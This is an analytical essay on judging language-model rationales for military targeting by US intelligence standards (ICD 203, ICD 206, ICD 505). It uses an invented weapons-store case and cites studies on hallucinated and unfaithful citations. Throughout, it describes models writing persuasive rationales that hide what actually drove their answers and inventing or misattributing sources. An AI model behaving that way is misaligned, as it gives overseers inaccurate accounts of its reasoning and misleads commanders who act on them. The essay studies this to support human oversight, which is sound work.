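# Judging Language-Model Rationales by the US Intelligence Community's Analytic Standards

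## What the directive asks and what a model-written rationale is

Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203) sets out what US intelligence analysts must do when they write up conclusions. The fifth of its five analytic standards contains nine numbered requirements, called tradecraft standards, on matters such as describing the quality of a source or weighing alternative explanations. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, issues the directive. The agencies train their analysts on it and grade samples of their reports against it.

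Language models, which are programs that generate text in response to other text, can now produce something that looks much like a short intelligence assessment, with a conclusion, some evidence and a brief statement of how certain the conclusion is. Anyone who has to act on such a text has reason to hold it to the standards a human analyst must meet, especially in military targeting, where the conclusion may lead to a strike. Many of these standards are easy to apply to a model's text, but some rest on the assumption that authors know roughly why they believe what they write, and that assumption is weaker for a language model.

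### Why the directive exists

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, a formal joint assessment, on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. Almost all of the agencies' prewar judgments about these weapons were wrong, and readers had no good way to tell how much of the analysis rested on assumptions. NIU (2024), a study from the government's National Intelligence University, points out that the estimate also attached levels of confidence to its judgments without explaining them.

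Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act in 2004. Fingar (2024), in *From Mandate to Results*, traces the act to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the war in Iraq. He was the official who had to carry out its provisions on analysis. Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman (2018), in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, quote the passage of the act most relevant here. It calls for checks on whether intelligence products draw on all available sources, describe the reliability of those sources, express uncertainty properly, separate intelligence from the analysts' assumptions and judgments, and include alternative analyses where appropriate.

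ODNI turned these demands into the first version of ICD 203 in June 2007. According to CENTRA Technology's *Government-Private Sector Analytic Tradecraft Standards* (2020), a conference report written for ODNI, George H. W. Bush issued analytic standards as head of the CIA in 1976, which became the foundation for the later ones. Fingar says most of the new requirements repackaged methods that analysts already used.

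The 2007 text required analysts to state their confidence in a judgment but did not define confidence, and NIU describes years of confusion over how it differed from probability. The January 2015 revision, which is now in force, separated the two. It also included a requirement on visual material, which CENTRA Technology traces to 2014, when President Obama began receiving his intelligence briefings on a tablet.

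Two technical amendments followed. One concerns the analytic ombuds, the official to whom analysts can bring complaints of bias or political pressure. The published copy of the directive, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), appears to date this amendment 21 January 2022, but that cannot be right, because the amendment cites a memorandum of 22 August 2022. DoD OIG's *Evaluation of Controls over the Application of Analytic Standards* (2023), from the Pentagon's inspector general, gives 21 December 2022, which is consistent with the memorandum's date.

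The other amendment, undated in ODNI's copy, requires agencies to train their analysts on the standards every year. A law of 23 December 2022 had ordered such training and set a deadline of 180 days, according to the statutory text reproduced by CustomsMobile. That deadline fell in June 2023, and the intelligence community's web page *IC Analytic Standards* records a new approval of the directive that same month. The approval was probably the training amendment, though neither source links the two. Judging by the changes listed in the two amendments, neither altered the standards themselves.

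Marcoci and colleagues collect objections to the directive as a response to the failures of 2001 and 2002. Some critics blame policymakers more than analysts for those failures. Others find the standards so broad that they amount to common sense, or argue that good analysis is a matter of insight, which no list of requirements can capture. The last objection also has some force for machine-written text, since a program trained on a great deal of competent prose may easily satisfy a list of requirements.

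### The standards in plain words

The first four analytic standards are short. Analysts must be objective, which includes being aware of their own assumptions and reasoning, staying alert to the influence of existing judgments, and considering contrary information. They must keep political considerations out, so that no preference for a policy shapes a judgment. Their work must reach its readers in time for them to act on it. It must also draw on all the relevant information available and address critical gaps. The fifth standard requires every product to follow the nine tradecraft standards:

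1. Describe the quality and credibility of the sources, data and methods behind the analysis.
2. Express and explain the uncertainty of major judgments, covering both how likely something is and how much confidence the analyst has in the basis for that judgment.
3. Keep the underlying intelligence apart from the analyst's assumptions and judgments.
4. Identify and assess plausible alternative explanations.
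5. Give customers (the officials or commanders who use the product) something relevant to their needs, and address its implications.
6. Argue clearly and logically, put the main message first, and acknowledge significant information on either side.
7. Explain how a judgment agrees with or departs from earlier ones.
8. Make the most accurate judgments that the information allows, without avoiding the difficult ones.
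9. Use visual material where it conveys something better than prose does.

The directive defines a "judgment" as a conclusion based on intelligence information, analysis and assumptions, and an "assumption" as a supposition that frames or supports an argument.

Other sources describe these lists differently. Marcoci and colleagues give four analytic standards, omitting the one on using all available sources, and the intelligence community's web page calls both lists "tradecraft standards."

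CENTRA Technology describes ICD 203 as an ethical document that sets out what characteristics analysis should have but leaves open how to do it. Accordingly, evaluators in the agencies' review programmes rate finished products against the standards. ICD 203 addresses analysts throughout and does not mention machine-written text. ODNI has since issued a separate directive on artificial intelligence, ICD 505, which FAS's *Intelligence Community Directives* dates to January 2025.

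### An invented case

The following case is invented, and all its details and figures are illustrative. A military headquarters asks a language model whether a certain building is a weapons store or a repair workshop. The model has a file of five items to work from:

1. a human source's second-hand report of crates at the building, three weeks old;
2. recent imagery of covered trucks at the building at night;
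3. an official registry entry for a repair business at the address;
4. an intercepted telephone call in which someone orders brake parts;
5. a note from the headquarters that already calls the building a weapons store.

The model answers: "The building is very likely a weapons store. Imagery shows covered trucks arriving at night, and a source reports crates being unloaded. The registered repair business is a cover."

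This is quite good as prose. The conclusion comes first, and "very likely" is the directive's term for a probability of 80 to 95 per cent. Two kinds of evidence support the conclusion, and the last sentence addresses the obvious objection.

The answer also leaves out items 4 and 5. Item 4 counts against the conclusion, because a repair workshop orders brake parts, and anyone who compares the answer with the file can see that it is missing. Item 5, the note, agrees with the conclusion. A reader can't tell from the answer's three sentences whether the model gave the note no weight and reached the same view from the imagery and the source, or settled on the conclusion because of the note and then found evidence to support it.

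The headquarters receives a second opinion only in the first situation. In the second, it gets its own opinion back with evidence attached, and may well treat that as confirmation.

### Rationales and what produces an answer

A rationale is the text a model gives a reader to justify its judgment or recommendation. In the invented case, it is the second and third sentences of the answer. Many current models also write a reasoning trace, which is intermediate text, sometimes very long, that comes before the answer. Depending on the product, a reader may see the whole trace, a summary of it, or none of it.

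A rationale is faithful if it correctly reports what influenced the model's judgment. It is plausible if a reader finds it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. If the headquarters note did decide the answer, a faithful rationale would have read something like "The headquarters already calls this building a weapons store, and I followed the note." A commander would not find that persuasive but would learn far more from it than from the polished version.

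Faithfulness is also separate from accuracy. A model can faithfully report bad reasons, and it can correctly conclude that the building holds weapons while giving an unfaithful rationale.

No account of reasons lists every influence, so a rationale can omit a trivial one and still be faithful. It is unfaithful if it omits an item that affected the answer. Researchers can check for this with an intervention test, in which they change one item in the input and rerun the model. Here, they would remove the headquarters note from the file and see whether the model still answered "very likely".

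A language model can write a justification that did not produce its answer because of how it generates text. It writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of one. At each step, a neural network takes in all the text so far, which here means the question, all five items in the file and whatever the model has already written. The network computes a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one, and the process repeats.

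When the model writes "Imagery shows", its input already includes the conclusion "very likely a weapons store". In the human writing that models learn from, a stated conclusion usually comes with support, so the model is likely to write supporting sentences next, whatever led it to that conclusion. The model has some access to its earlier internal states as it writes, so information about what drove the answer may be available to it, but nothing in the procedure ensures that its sentences describe what drove the answer.

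Training does not obviously close the gap. Developers first train a model on a very large body of text, then adjust it towards answers that earn good ratings from people or automated graders. Someone who rates the answer about the building can tell whether the argument is clear and fits the file, but cannot see what moved the network towards "weapons store". Such ratings therefore reward plausible rationales, and reward faithful ones only to the extent that they are also plausible.

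Asking for the reasons first helps somewhat, because the model has them in front of it when it writes its conclusion, so they can influence it. The same is true of a reasoning trace. In both cases, though, the headquarters note is in the input from the start and can affect both the evidence the model brings up and the conclusion it reaches. In some experiments, models' explanations, including their reasoning traces, left out a cue that had changed their answer.

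### What the text shows and what the judgment rests on

Most of ICD 203 concerns things that a reviewer can check on the page, such as whether the product uses one of the permitted terms for likelihood, puts the main message first, mentions an alternative, and stays consistent from one paragraph to the next. For some checks the reviewer also needs the underlying file, as with the missing telephone call. All of these checks apply in the same way whether a person or a model wrote the text.

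A smaller group of requirements reaches behind the page. Under the first tradecraft standard, ODNI asks products to identify the sources and methods "upon which judgments are based", and encourages summaries that explain which sources matter most to the key judgments. Merely naming some sources that agree with the judgment would not meet that wording. The seventh asks how new information or different reasoning "led to" a judgment, which is a question about causes. The standard of objectivity asks analysts to be aware of their own reasoning. A text can contain a claim on any of these points, but the claim may be false, and the text alone will not reveal it. In the invented case the gap looks like this:

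| Requirement | What a reviewer can see in the answer | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the sources behind the judgment (tradecraft standard 1) | It cites the imagery and the human source | Whether those items or the headquarters note carried the judgment |
| Explain how far the judgment depends on assumptions (tradecraft standard 2) | It asserts that the repair business is a cover | Whether the model would have answered differently without that idea |
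| Relate the judgment to earlier ones (tradecraft standard 7) | It is silent on the headquarters' existing view | Whether the model reached the same view separately or adopted it |
| Be aware of one's own reasoning (objectivity) | Nothing | Whether the model has any such awareness to draw on |
| Keep policy preferences out of the judgment (political independence) | The wording is neutral | Whether the apparent wishes of the headquarters moved the answer |

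ICD 203 gives reviewers no procedure for verifying claims of this sort, so in effect it treats the author as the authority on them. That presumption is workable for a human analyst, who read particular reports, argued about them with colleagues, and can answer questions from memory a week later. The analyst usually has notes and drafts as well. At a conference that CENTRA Technology reported on, Australian officials said their finished products need not show all the background work, because the record behind each one stays open to audit for years.

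The presumption was never very strong even for people. Psychologists have found that people often give sincere but mistaken accounts of why they chose as they did, and people writing a report for a superior often improve their reasons as they draft. The directive allows for this by requiring analysts to use techniques that "reveal and mitigate bias", which would have little to reveal if analysts could already see all their own reasons. Fingar similarly writes that analysts had applied the older methods "consciously or not".

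An episode from the Iraq affair shows that people's stated grounds can differ from their actual grounds. "Curve Ball" was the code name of arguably the most important source for the claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons plants. Marcoci and colleagues report that the only US intelligence official to have met him raised doubts about his credibility. The deputy chief of the CIA's Iraq task force replied that the war would happen regardless of what Curve Ball had or had not said. The parallel is loose, because the reply concerned a decision to go to war rather than an analytic judgment. Still, a paper could have cited Curve Ball in perfect form while the people handling it believed that what he said made no difference.

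Most of the support for the presumption is missing when a model writes the rationale. No colleagues watched it produce the answer, and a reviewer cannot read the enormous amount of arithmetic behind the answer as a set of reasons. If the reviewer asks the model to explain its answer, it generates another rationale by the same process, usually with the first one in its input, so agreement between the two is poor corroboration. A reasoning trace, if there is one, is the closest equivalent to an analyst's working notes and so deserves attention, but it raises the same question because the model wrote it too.

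A model is easier to examine than an analyst in one respect. A reviewer with access to the model can take the headquarters note out of the file and run the question again, which is impossible with an analyst who has already read the note.

Marcoci and colleagues find that optimism about ICD 203 rests on three assumptions: that different evaluators can apply the standards consistently, that high scores go with good reasoning, and that good reasoning goes with accurate judgments. Judging a model's rationale requires a further assumption, that the written reasoning is the reasoning that produced the answer. Suppose the headquarters note had called the building a repair workshop, and the model tends to follow such notes. It could then have written an equally fluent answer from the same file, citing the registry entry and the order for brake parts and explaining the trucks as night deliveries.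 Both answers might score well against the standards, and at least one would be wrong about the building.

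## Deciding which rules apply and who answers for the text

A reviewer must first decide whether ICD 203 governs the model's text. That depends much more on who issues the text and how they use it than on what it looks like. The same three sentences about the building could be a finished assessment, an analyst's draft, or text beside a map in a targeting tool.

### Product, input or tool output

ICD 203 binds the members of the intelligence community, which are listed in US law and include the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) and the intelligence elements of the armed services. ODNI applies the standards to "each analytic product" but does not define the phrase. Agencies adapt how they apply the standards to a product's purpose, sources, deadline and customers, so a paragraph written in ten minutes gets lighter treatment but is not exempt. A product may also consist entirely of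 visual material, so a map with the building marked "weapons store" could count as one.

The head of each agency must ensure that the products it issues apply the standards. If an agency issues a model's answer as its own assessment, it can't excuse any failings by saying that no analyst wrote it. All the standards apply, including those a model is poorly placed to meet.

More often, an analyst will read the model's answer and then write a paper, and the standards apply to the paper. The first tradecraft standard calls for a description of how the analyst reached the conclusion, and the model's answer is part of that. Collins (2026), in *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI*, reports that the CIA plans AI "coworkers" that help draft and edit judgments but leave the thinking to analysts.

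This distinction may be hard to maintain in practice. An analyst under pressure can change a few words of the model's answer and sign it. According to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It* (June 2026), some AI-generated products already reach policymakers with minimal human involvement. A reviewer can check for this by asking the analyst to defend the conclusion from the five items in the file, without looking at the model's answer. An analyst who can't has in effect issued the model's text, and the reviewer should judge that text as a product.

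Suppose a targeting tool puts the building on a list of proposed targets, shows the three sentences, and recommends a strike. If an operations staff outside the intelligence community runs the tool, ICD 203 does not bind them. Even inside the community, the recommendation is not quite an analytic judgment as the directive defines one. It depends partly on the conclusion from intelligence that the building is a weapons store, but also on the commander's orders, the law of war, and who lives nearby.

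The reviewer should therefore separate the recommendation from the claim about the building. The recommendation needs a legal and operational review, which no analytic standard provides. The reviewer can still choose to judge the claim by ICD 203, even if not required to, because the evidence for it is as strong or weak as it would be in an intelligence report.

### Military staffs and the standards

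Use of the standards in the armed forces has varied with the level of command. In *The Limits of Intuition*, published in War on the Rocks, James Kwoun, an Army major assigned to the DIA, argued that the Army had not adopted them, although the national agencies and the combatant commands (the large joint headquarters that run US operations) had. Army analysts at lower levels had no formal standards and relied largely on intuition. Kwoun blamed a belief that the standards suit only unhurried work for senior officials.

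Kwoun answers that belief with the example of the DIA, which applies the standards even to one-paragraph notes that alert policymakers to new events. In a crisis, the DIA relaxes enforcement of some standards without changing the standards themselves. He points out that Army analysts do similar work when they rush targeting information to a commander.

One of his hypothetical cases shows what can happen when analysts neither state an assumption nor recheck it. An enemy has so far given its upgraded tanks only to elite divisions, and analysts assume that this will continue. When four such tanks appear, the analysts warn the commander that an elite division is arriving, but the tanks belong to an ordinary division.

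Kwoun's account is several years old and cites an inspector general's report from December 2018. *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) lists in its notes another article by Kwoun, published in 2021, on the need for the standards in large-scale ground combat. Presumably the Army had not satisfied him by then, but its policy may have changed since, so a reviewer on an Army staff should ask which standards the unit's current guidance prescribes.

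US joint targeting doctrine has its own check, called vetting, in which intelligence staff assess the accuracy of the intelligence behind a proposed target. A separate step, validation, covers the commander's guidance and the law of war. Vetting is the natural place to apply ICD 203 to a model's rationale. But vetting is meant to check accuracy, and an officer who confirms that the imagery shows trucks at night still does not know whether the model relied on that imagery.

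### What the directive on AI requires

ICD 505, *Artificial Intelligence* (ODNI, 2025), is the intelligence community's directive on AI and comes closest to a rule written for this problem. The Director of National Intelligence signed it on 17 January 2025. A later amendment removed the diversity office's roles but left the clauses on analysis unchanged.

The clause that matters most here requires agencies, "when relevant", to design and deploy AI so that their personnel can adhere to ICD 203 and to ICD 206, the companion directive on citing sources. The directive does not define "when relevant". This wording leaves people responsible for meeting the standards, so an agency does not necessarily breach the clause by deploying a model whose answers fall short of ICD 203, provided that an analyst can still use the model to produce work that complies.

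Responsibility also stays with people. Personnel "remain responsible and accountable" for the analysis, decisions and outcomes they derive from AI. If the building turns out to be a repair workshop, an analyst who passed on the model's judgment cannot hand the blame to the model. Several other clauses give a reviewer something to work with:

| Requirement in ICD 505 | Use in the invented case | Limit |
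|---|---|---|
| Inform recipients when AI produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, for example by a watermark | The commander learns that a model wrote the answer | Agencies may omit the notice for operational, security or source-protection reasons |
| Enable personnel to review, challenge, and reject or replace AI findings when appropriate | An analyst can refuse the "weapons store" conclusion | The analyst needs grounds, and the rationale leaves out the headquarters note |
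| Keep data traceable across inputs and outputs as far as practicable | The record should show that the note was in the file | The record does not show whether the note affected the answer |
| Keep AI auditable and audit it periodically | Auditors could run an intervention test | The directive does not prescribe one |
| Register each model and track its provenance | A reviewer can find out which model gave the answer | Officials decide later what each registry entry must contain |

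Traceability and registration matter most for testing whether a rationale is faithful, because an intervention test needs the original input and the same version of the model. If the agency has since replaced the model, rerunning the input on the new one gives only weak evidence about why the old one called the building a weapons store. No clause in ICD 505 itself requires a model's explanation to reflect how the model reached its answer.

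The exemptions could matter a good deal in targeting. ICD 505 applies only its risk-management framework to AI that anyone can use free of charge, provided the agency uses it lawfully, unmodified and on the same terms as the public. The clauses on notice and traceability therefore do not apply when an analyst asks a free chatbot an unclassified question, although ICD 203 still covers any resulting product. Trials of AI for a purchasing decision are also exempt.

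Another exemption applies to agencies within a larger department, such as the military services' intelligence elements within the Pentagon. It covers AI that the department supplies, as long as nobody uses it for intelligence purposes or hosts it on intelligence networks. A targeting tool on an operational network might qualify, depending on whether choosing targets counts as an intelligence purpose. The directive does not settle that question, so a reviewer may need a ruling from the agency's chief AI officer or lawyers.

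### Whether the directives are still in force

ODNI appears not to have replaced or rescinded either directive by the summer of 2026. ODNI's list of directives included both in April, as did an archived version of that list captured on 30 July and an independent list from FAS captured on 22 July. This evidence is imperfect because ODNI no longer updates the archived page, and the FAS list omits known amendments to both directives, so it could easily miss another. ODNI's page also has a notice that the community's policies are under review for compliance with "Executive direction".

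In February 2026 the CIA (2026) announced that its director had ordered 19 products retracted or substantively revised. It said the products did not meet CIA and intelligence community tradecraft standards and were not independent of political consideration. Whether or not those criticisms were fair, the agency was treating the standards as binding.

The status of ICD 505 is less certain, because several of its clauses refer to National Security Memorandum 25, President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI. Nguyen and Horowitz explain in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* that President Trump replaced that memorandum with National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) on 5 June 2026. Edwards (2026) reports in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* that the new memorandum also rescinds "associated guidance".

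ICD 505 requires agencies to assess the impact of their AI consistently with the Biden memorandum and to include the memorandum's minimum safeguards in their risk management. The memorandum has since been rescinded. The directive's clauses on accountability, notice, traceability and ICD 203 do not mention the memorandum, and the directive cites statutes and an older executive order as its authority, so these clauses seem to remain in force unless ODNI withdraws them.

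A reviewer should look for newer texts before relying on any clause described here, because more rules are coming. NSPM-11 directs two government bodies to issue policy on AI in national security systems, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. The memorandum also gave the Pentagon ninety days to revise its directive on autonomous weapons, a deadline that passed in early September 2026. ExecutiveGov's *Inside ODNI's Push to Modernize IC Technology* reports that ODNI is working on a policy blueprint and standards to speed the adoption of AI.

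Horowitz finds more continuity than change in accountability. NSPM-11 makes commanders responsible for ensuring that their forces use AI appropriately, within a human chain of command that runs up to the president. In the invented case, the analyst would answer for the judgment about the building, and the commander for how the headquarters used the model. Neither can do that well without a way to find out what the model's answer was based on.

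### Proposals to change the standards

McMahon, a government intelligence analyst who wrote his paper at Harvard's Belfer Center, wants ICD 203 to make clear who is responsible for the analysis. He proposes adding to its objectivity standard a requirement that analysts who use generative AI rely on their independent judgment in writing an assessment and be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. He worries about over-reliance, and cites studies in which some office workers did better with an AI tool while others let its output replace their own judgment.

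The proposal partly avoids the problem of unfaithful rationales, because if analysts must have their own reasons, it matters less whether the model's stated reasons are the real ones. This would work well for an analyst who studies the five items and writes down a view before opening the model's answer.

McMahon's proposed wording would work less well for an analyst who reads the model's answer first. That analyst might sincerely adopt the imagery and the crates as reasons, explain them fluently, and satisfy the wording, even though the model had drawn the conclusion from the headquarters note. The wording does not specify when the analyst must form the judgment. Requiring analysts to record a view before seeing the model's would make it considerably stronger.

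He also recommends that agencies build their tools around four principles of explainable AI from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. One is that explanations should correctly reflect the process that generated the output, a property called faithfulness. Developers cannot yet guarantee this for a language model, so a tool's designers could adopt the principle and still fail to meet it.

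McMahon also describes what a tool would need to do to separate assumptions from evidence and present alternatives. He recommends a standing working group on AI and the standards, and a "pre-mortem", an exercise in which people imagine a failure before it happens. One committee would work out how agencies are likely to use a tool, and another would examine how that use could contribute to an intelligence failure. A good scenario to give them would be a model that repeats a headquarters' existing view and attaches new evidence to it.

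An opinion article in The Cipher Brief proposes extending the standards to cover the data that goes into a model, a record of the prompts, and the reasons for choosing that model. In the invented case, a full record of the input would reveal the headquarters note and make an intervention test possible. Recording the reasons for choosing a model would also guard against a staff putting the question to several models and keeping the answer its commander will like. A log of every run would work better, since a staff can invent a reason afterwards.

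According to the article, the directive on AI includes provisions intended to close this gap, but more work is necessary. The article also warns that tradecraft can become "performative". Keeping a large archive of prompts that nobody reruns would be an example.

Leaving ICD 203 unchanged is defensible. The first tradecraft standard already requires analysts to describe their "methodologies", and McMahon accepts that the word is broad enough to cover a statement of what an AI tool contributed. He also reads the objectivity standard's warning about existing judgments as extending to other influences on analysts' reasoning. Agencies may also write supplemental standards for their own missions, so an agency that wants prompt records can require them without waiting for ODNI.

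McMahon cautions that analysts may not know when or how an AI tool shaped the material they work from. That is true, but new wording in ICD 203 would not solve the problem. The people who run the tools would need to keep better records.

A stronger objection is that "methodologies" may be too narrow a word for what a model does. *Quiet Cognitive Coup of GenAI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, argues that earlier technologies largely changed the inputs to analysis while people still did the reasoning. Generative AI can also supply hypotheses and construct a narrative. An analyst could describe the method as "a language model assisted in summarising the reporting" and leave out that the model also supplied the conclusion.

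Reviewers could probably deal with that under the existing text by insisting on a fuller description. Neither the existing text nor the proposed additions would require anyone to test whether the reasons in a rationale affected the answer.

Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards* is a research question from the intelligence staff of the Air Force's 55th Wing, who ask how anyone could verify that a language model complies with ICD 203 on objectivity, political independence and traceability to sources. The staff offer no answer. The Cipher Brief was still asking in June 2026 how to source AI-assisted analysis and keep it distinct from human judgment. Traceability is the easiest of the 55th Wing's three properties to check, since a reviewer can compare each item the model cites with the file.

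## Checking the sources a rationale cites

Comparing each cited item with the file is a sound start, but the sourcing rules require more. Tradecraft standard 1 refers analysts to ICD 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*. FAS dates it to January 2015 and still listed it in July 2026. ICD 206 binds agencies only for the types of product they designate, all of which are based mainly on intelligence reports, diplomatic reports or public information. A reviewer can still apply its rules to the output of a targeting tool.

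### What ICD 206 requires

ODNI requires a numbered endnote whenever the text names a source and whenever a "specific aspect of analysis", such as a judgment or a confidence level, depends on one. The endnote should cite the most original source that has the information in a usable form. Analysts may list background reading, but only separately from these endnotes. So if the text doesn't name an endnote's source, the reader can infer that some part of the analysis depends on it.

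ICD 206 also defines a source broadly, as anything that "comprises, contributes to, affects, or is used to evaluate" the basis for the analysis. Under that definition, if the headquarters note in the invented case affected the model's answer, it was a source and the model should have cited it.

Each source also needs a descriptor, a short statement of what affects its quality or credibility. The descriptor can cover the information's accuracy and age, how the source learned it, any motive or bias, and the chance that an adversary planted it. For an intelligence report, analysts must take the descriptor from the report itself. If they change it substantially, they must indicate the change and explain why.

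In a source summary statement, which ODNI encourages but does not require, analysts assess their sources as a set. They should name the most important sources, describe the strengths and weaknesses of the set, and note which sources corroborate or conflict with one another.

As an exception, an agency may send out a product for urgent work, including "time-sensitive or unit-level military operations", without full sourcing and reissue it with the sourcing within 30 days. In targeting, the strike may be over by then, so a commander considering a model's recommendation has good reason to ask for the sources first, especially as software can attach references to a file almost instantly.

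### Four questions about each citation

A reviewer can put four questions to every citation in a rationale:

1. Does the source exist?
2. Does it support the claim?
3. Does the rationale describe its quality correctly?
4. Did the judgment depend on it?

In the invented case, the model mentions imagery and a human source, and both are in the file. Checking this takes seconds when the file has five items, but in a database of thousands of reports the reviewer needs a serial number to look up.

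The sources support the rationale's claims less well. The human source reported crates at the building, but the model wrote that the source "reports crates being unloaded". The change implies a delivery, which fits with the trucks. Neither item mentions weapons. The registry entry shows only that someone registered a repair business, and nothing in it suggests that the business is a cover. McMahon wants AI tools to put exact wording from a source in quotation marks, which makes changes like this much easier to spot.

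The model also doesn't describe the quality of the human source. "A source reports" leaves out that the information is second-hand and three weeks old. A better sentence would be "Three weeks ago, a human source reported second-hand that there were crates at the building." A commander who read that would give the report less weight, since somebody may have moved the crates since. The original sighting may be even older, because the source heard about the crates from someone else.

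A model can also make the opposite error, writing "a reliable source" when the report contains no such rating. A reviewer can catch both errors by comparing the rationale with the original report.

An intervention test directly checks whether the judgment depended on the imagery and the crate report or on the headquarters note. Reading the documents will not settle this, and neither will a source summary. The model could easily add "This judgment rests mainly on the imagery, which the human source corroborates", and that sentence would look like what ODNI encourages even if it were false.

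The reviewer can, however, find out where the headquarters note came from. If the headquarters called the building a weapons store because it had read the same crate report, the note and the report would amount to one source, and a model that counted them as two would overstate the evidence. ODNI's preference for the most original source helps to prevent this, but the file does not record what the note was based on, so someone has to ask the headquarters.

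Citations that misstate what a conclusion was based on also mislead the people who manage intelligence collection. According to a technical specification from ODNI, agencies capture citations partly so that collectors can analyse how and how often analysts use their data, which helps officials manage collection. If models routinely cite human sources for conclusions they drew from a headquarters' existing view, those sources will look more useful than they are.

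### How often citations fail

A citation to something that does not exist is the easiest failure to measure. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, extracted web addresses from the answers of commercial models and tested whether each one worked. They compared ten models on DRBench (100 research queries in Chinese and English) and three on ExpertQA (2,177 questions from 32 fields). When an address failed, they looked for it in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. If the archive had no copy, they counted the address as hallucinated, meaning the model had probably made it up.

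On DRBench, the best model hallucinated 3.0 per cent of the web addresses it cited, and the worst hallucinated 13.3 per cent. When real pages that had since gone offline are also counted, between 5.4 and 18.5 per cent of addresses failed. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst on both measures in its "deep research" mode, in which the model searches repeatedly and writes a long report. It also cited the most addresses, at 113 per query, so a long list of references does not show careful sourcing. OpenAI's deep research agent hallucinated only 3.5 per cent of its addresses.

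These figures need some caution. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that a real page the archive never copied would count as hallucinated, but they also call their rates lower bounds. Their abstract gives 53,090 addresses for the DRBench comparison, but the counts for the ten models add up to 23,269. All the models date from 2024 and 2025, and developers have since released newer ones.

Software can remove most of these errors. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that checks addresses and had them answer 435 of the ExpertQA questions. The share of failed addresses fell below 1 per cent for all three, and for GPT-5.1 it fell from 16.0 to 0.6 per cent. The tool could not classify another 10 to 20 per cent of addresses, mostly because websites blocked it or required payment. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, ran the tool but kept proposing addresses it had already rejected.

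One concern in Air University's research question is that a model may wholly fabricate its sources. This should be the easiest problem to fix in a tool that works from a closed file, because a simple program can reject any citation whose serial number is not in the file. If an invented serial number still gets through, the tool has a basic fault, and staff should distrust its other citations until someone fixes it.

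Some citations lead to a real document that does not support the claim, a finding that *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) credits to Onweller and colleagues. The same paper notes that small verification programs can match large models at judging whether a text supports a claim, at a fraction of the cost. A headquarters could run one on every citation. The program might not flag a rationale that changes "crates at the building" to "crates being unloaded", so a person should still read the sources for any judgment that may lead to a strike.

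### Citations added after the answer

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) examines whether a model's statements depend on the documents it cites. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a common arrangement, software searches a collection of documents and puts the results into the model's input. Wallat and colleagues call a citation correct if the document supports the statement. They call it faithful only if the document was also among those retrieved and had a causal effect on the statement.

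They call one way of failing "post-rationalization". Asked for the capital of Germany, a model may answer "Berlin" from its training and then cite a retrieved page that agrees. The citation is correct, and a reader would see the same citation if the model had used the page to answer. In the invented case, the prior view would come from the headquarters note instead of training, but the effect on the reader is the same.

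How likely this is depends partly on how the tool is built:

- Some tools produce an answer first and then search for documents that support it.
- Others retrieve documents, produce an answer from them, and attach citations in a separate step.
- Others have the model write the citations as part of the answer.

Wallat and colleagues consider the first two designs inherently unfaithful because the step that adds citations plays no part in producing the answer. That is slightly too strong for a tool that already had the documents in its input when it wrote the answer, since the later step may happen to cite the ones that influenced the answer. Citations written with the answer may be faithful, but they aren't guaranteed to be. A reviewer should ask the supplier which design a tool uses, because the finished text looks the same whichever design is used.

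Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model that Cohere trained to write answers with citations. They gave it real users' questions that Wikipedia could answer, with five retrieved passages for each. They then took short cited phrases from its answers, such as "Emperor penguin". They pasted each phrase onto the end of a different document, where it had no context and supported nothing, and ran the question again. A model that cites only what it relies on should ignore the stray phrase.

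The model repeated the original phrase in 63 to 70 per cent of the reruns. In those reruns, it cited the altered document 12 per cent of the time when the document was chosen at random, 57 per cent when the document was relevant to the question but previously uncited, and 55 per cent when the model had already cited it for something else.

The paper's abstract reports that up to 57 per cent of citations lack faithfulness, which is more than the experiment shows. The 57 per cent is how often the model cited a planted phrase in the one of three artificial conditions that most encouraged it to, and the rate in ordinary answers could be much lower. Wallat and colleagues point out that the test also assumes that adding the phrase did not change how the model arrived at its answer. They tested one model from 2024 and call their own evidence limited.

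Still, the experiment shows that a model can attach a citation because the words match, and that such a citation looks like any other. Suppose someone at the headquarters had typed "suspected weapons store" into the caption of the night imagery. A model with this tendency might cite the imagery for its conclusion when only the caption supported it. The reviewer should therefore look at the image as well as its accompanying text.

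### Describing credibility and weighing it

A model could accurately describe the crate report as second-hand and three weeks old, and still give it as much weight as a first-hand report from yesterday. The description would meet tradecraft standard 1, and the reader would reasonably assume that the model had discounted the report.

To test whether a model weighs credibility, a reviewer can keep the report in the file and change only its quality. In one version, the source heard about the crates three weeks ago, and in the other, the source saw them yesterday. If the model answers "very likely" in both cases, the descriptor may have had no effect on its judgment.

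The imagery may also have been enough to support "very likely" on its own, in which case the source's quality would rightly make little difference. The comparison is more informative on a file where the crate report is the main evidence. It also needs several runs of each version, because a model can give different outputs for identical inputs, as Air University notes.

The experiment with planted phrases is some reason to doubt that models favor better evidence, since Command R+ often cited documents that could not serve as evidence for the statement. But the experiment measured which documents a model cites, and a model might cite carelessly while still giving more weight to better evidence. A staff will have to test its own tool to find out how it behaves.

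### Citing the model itself

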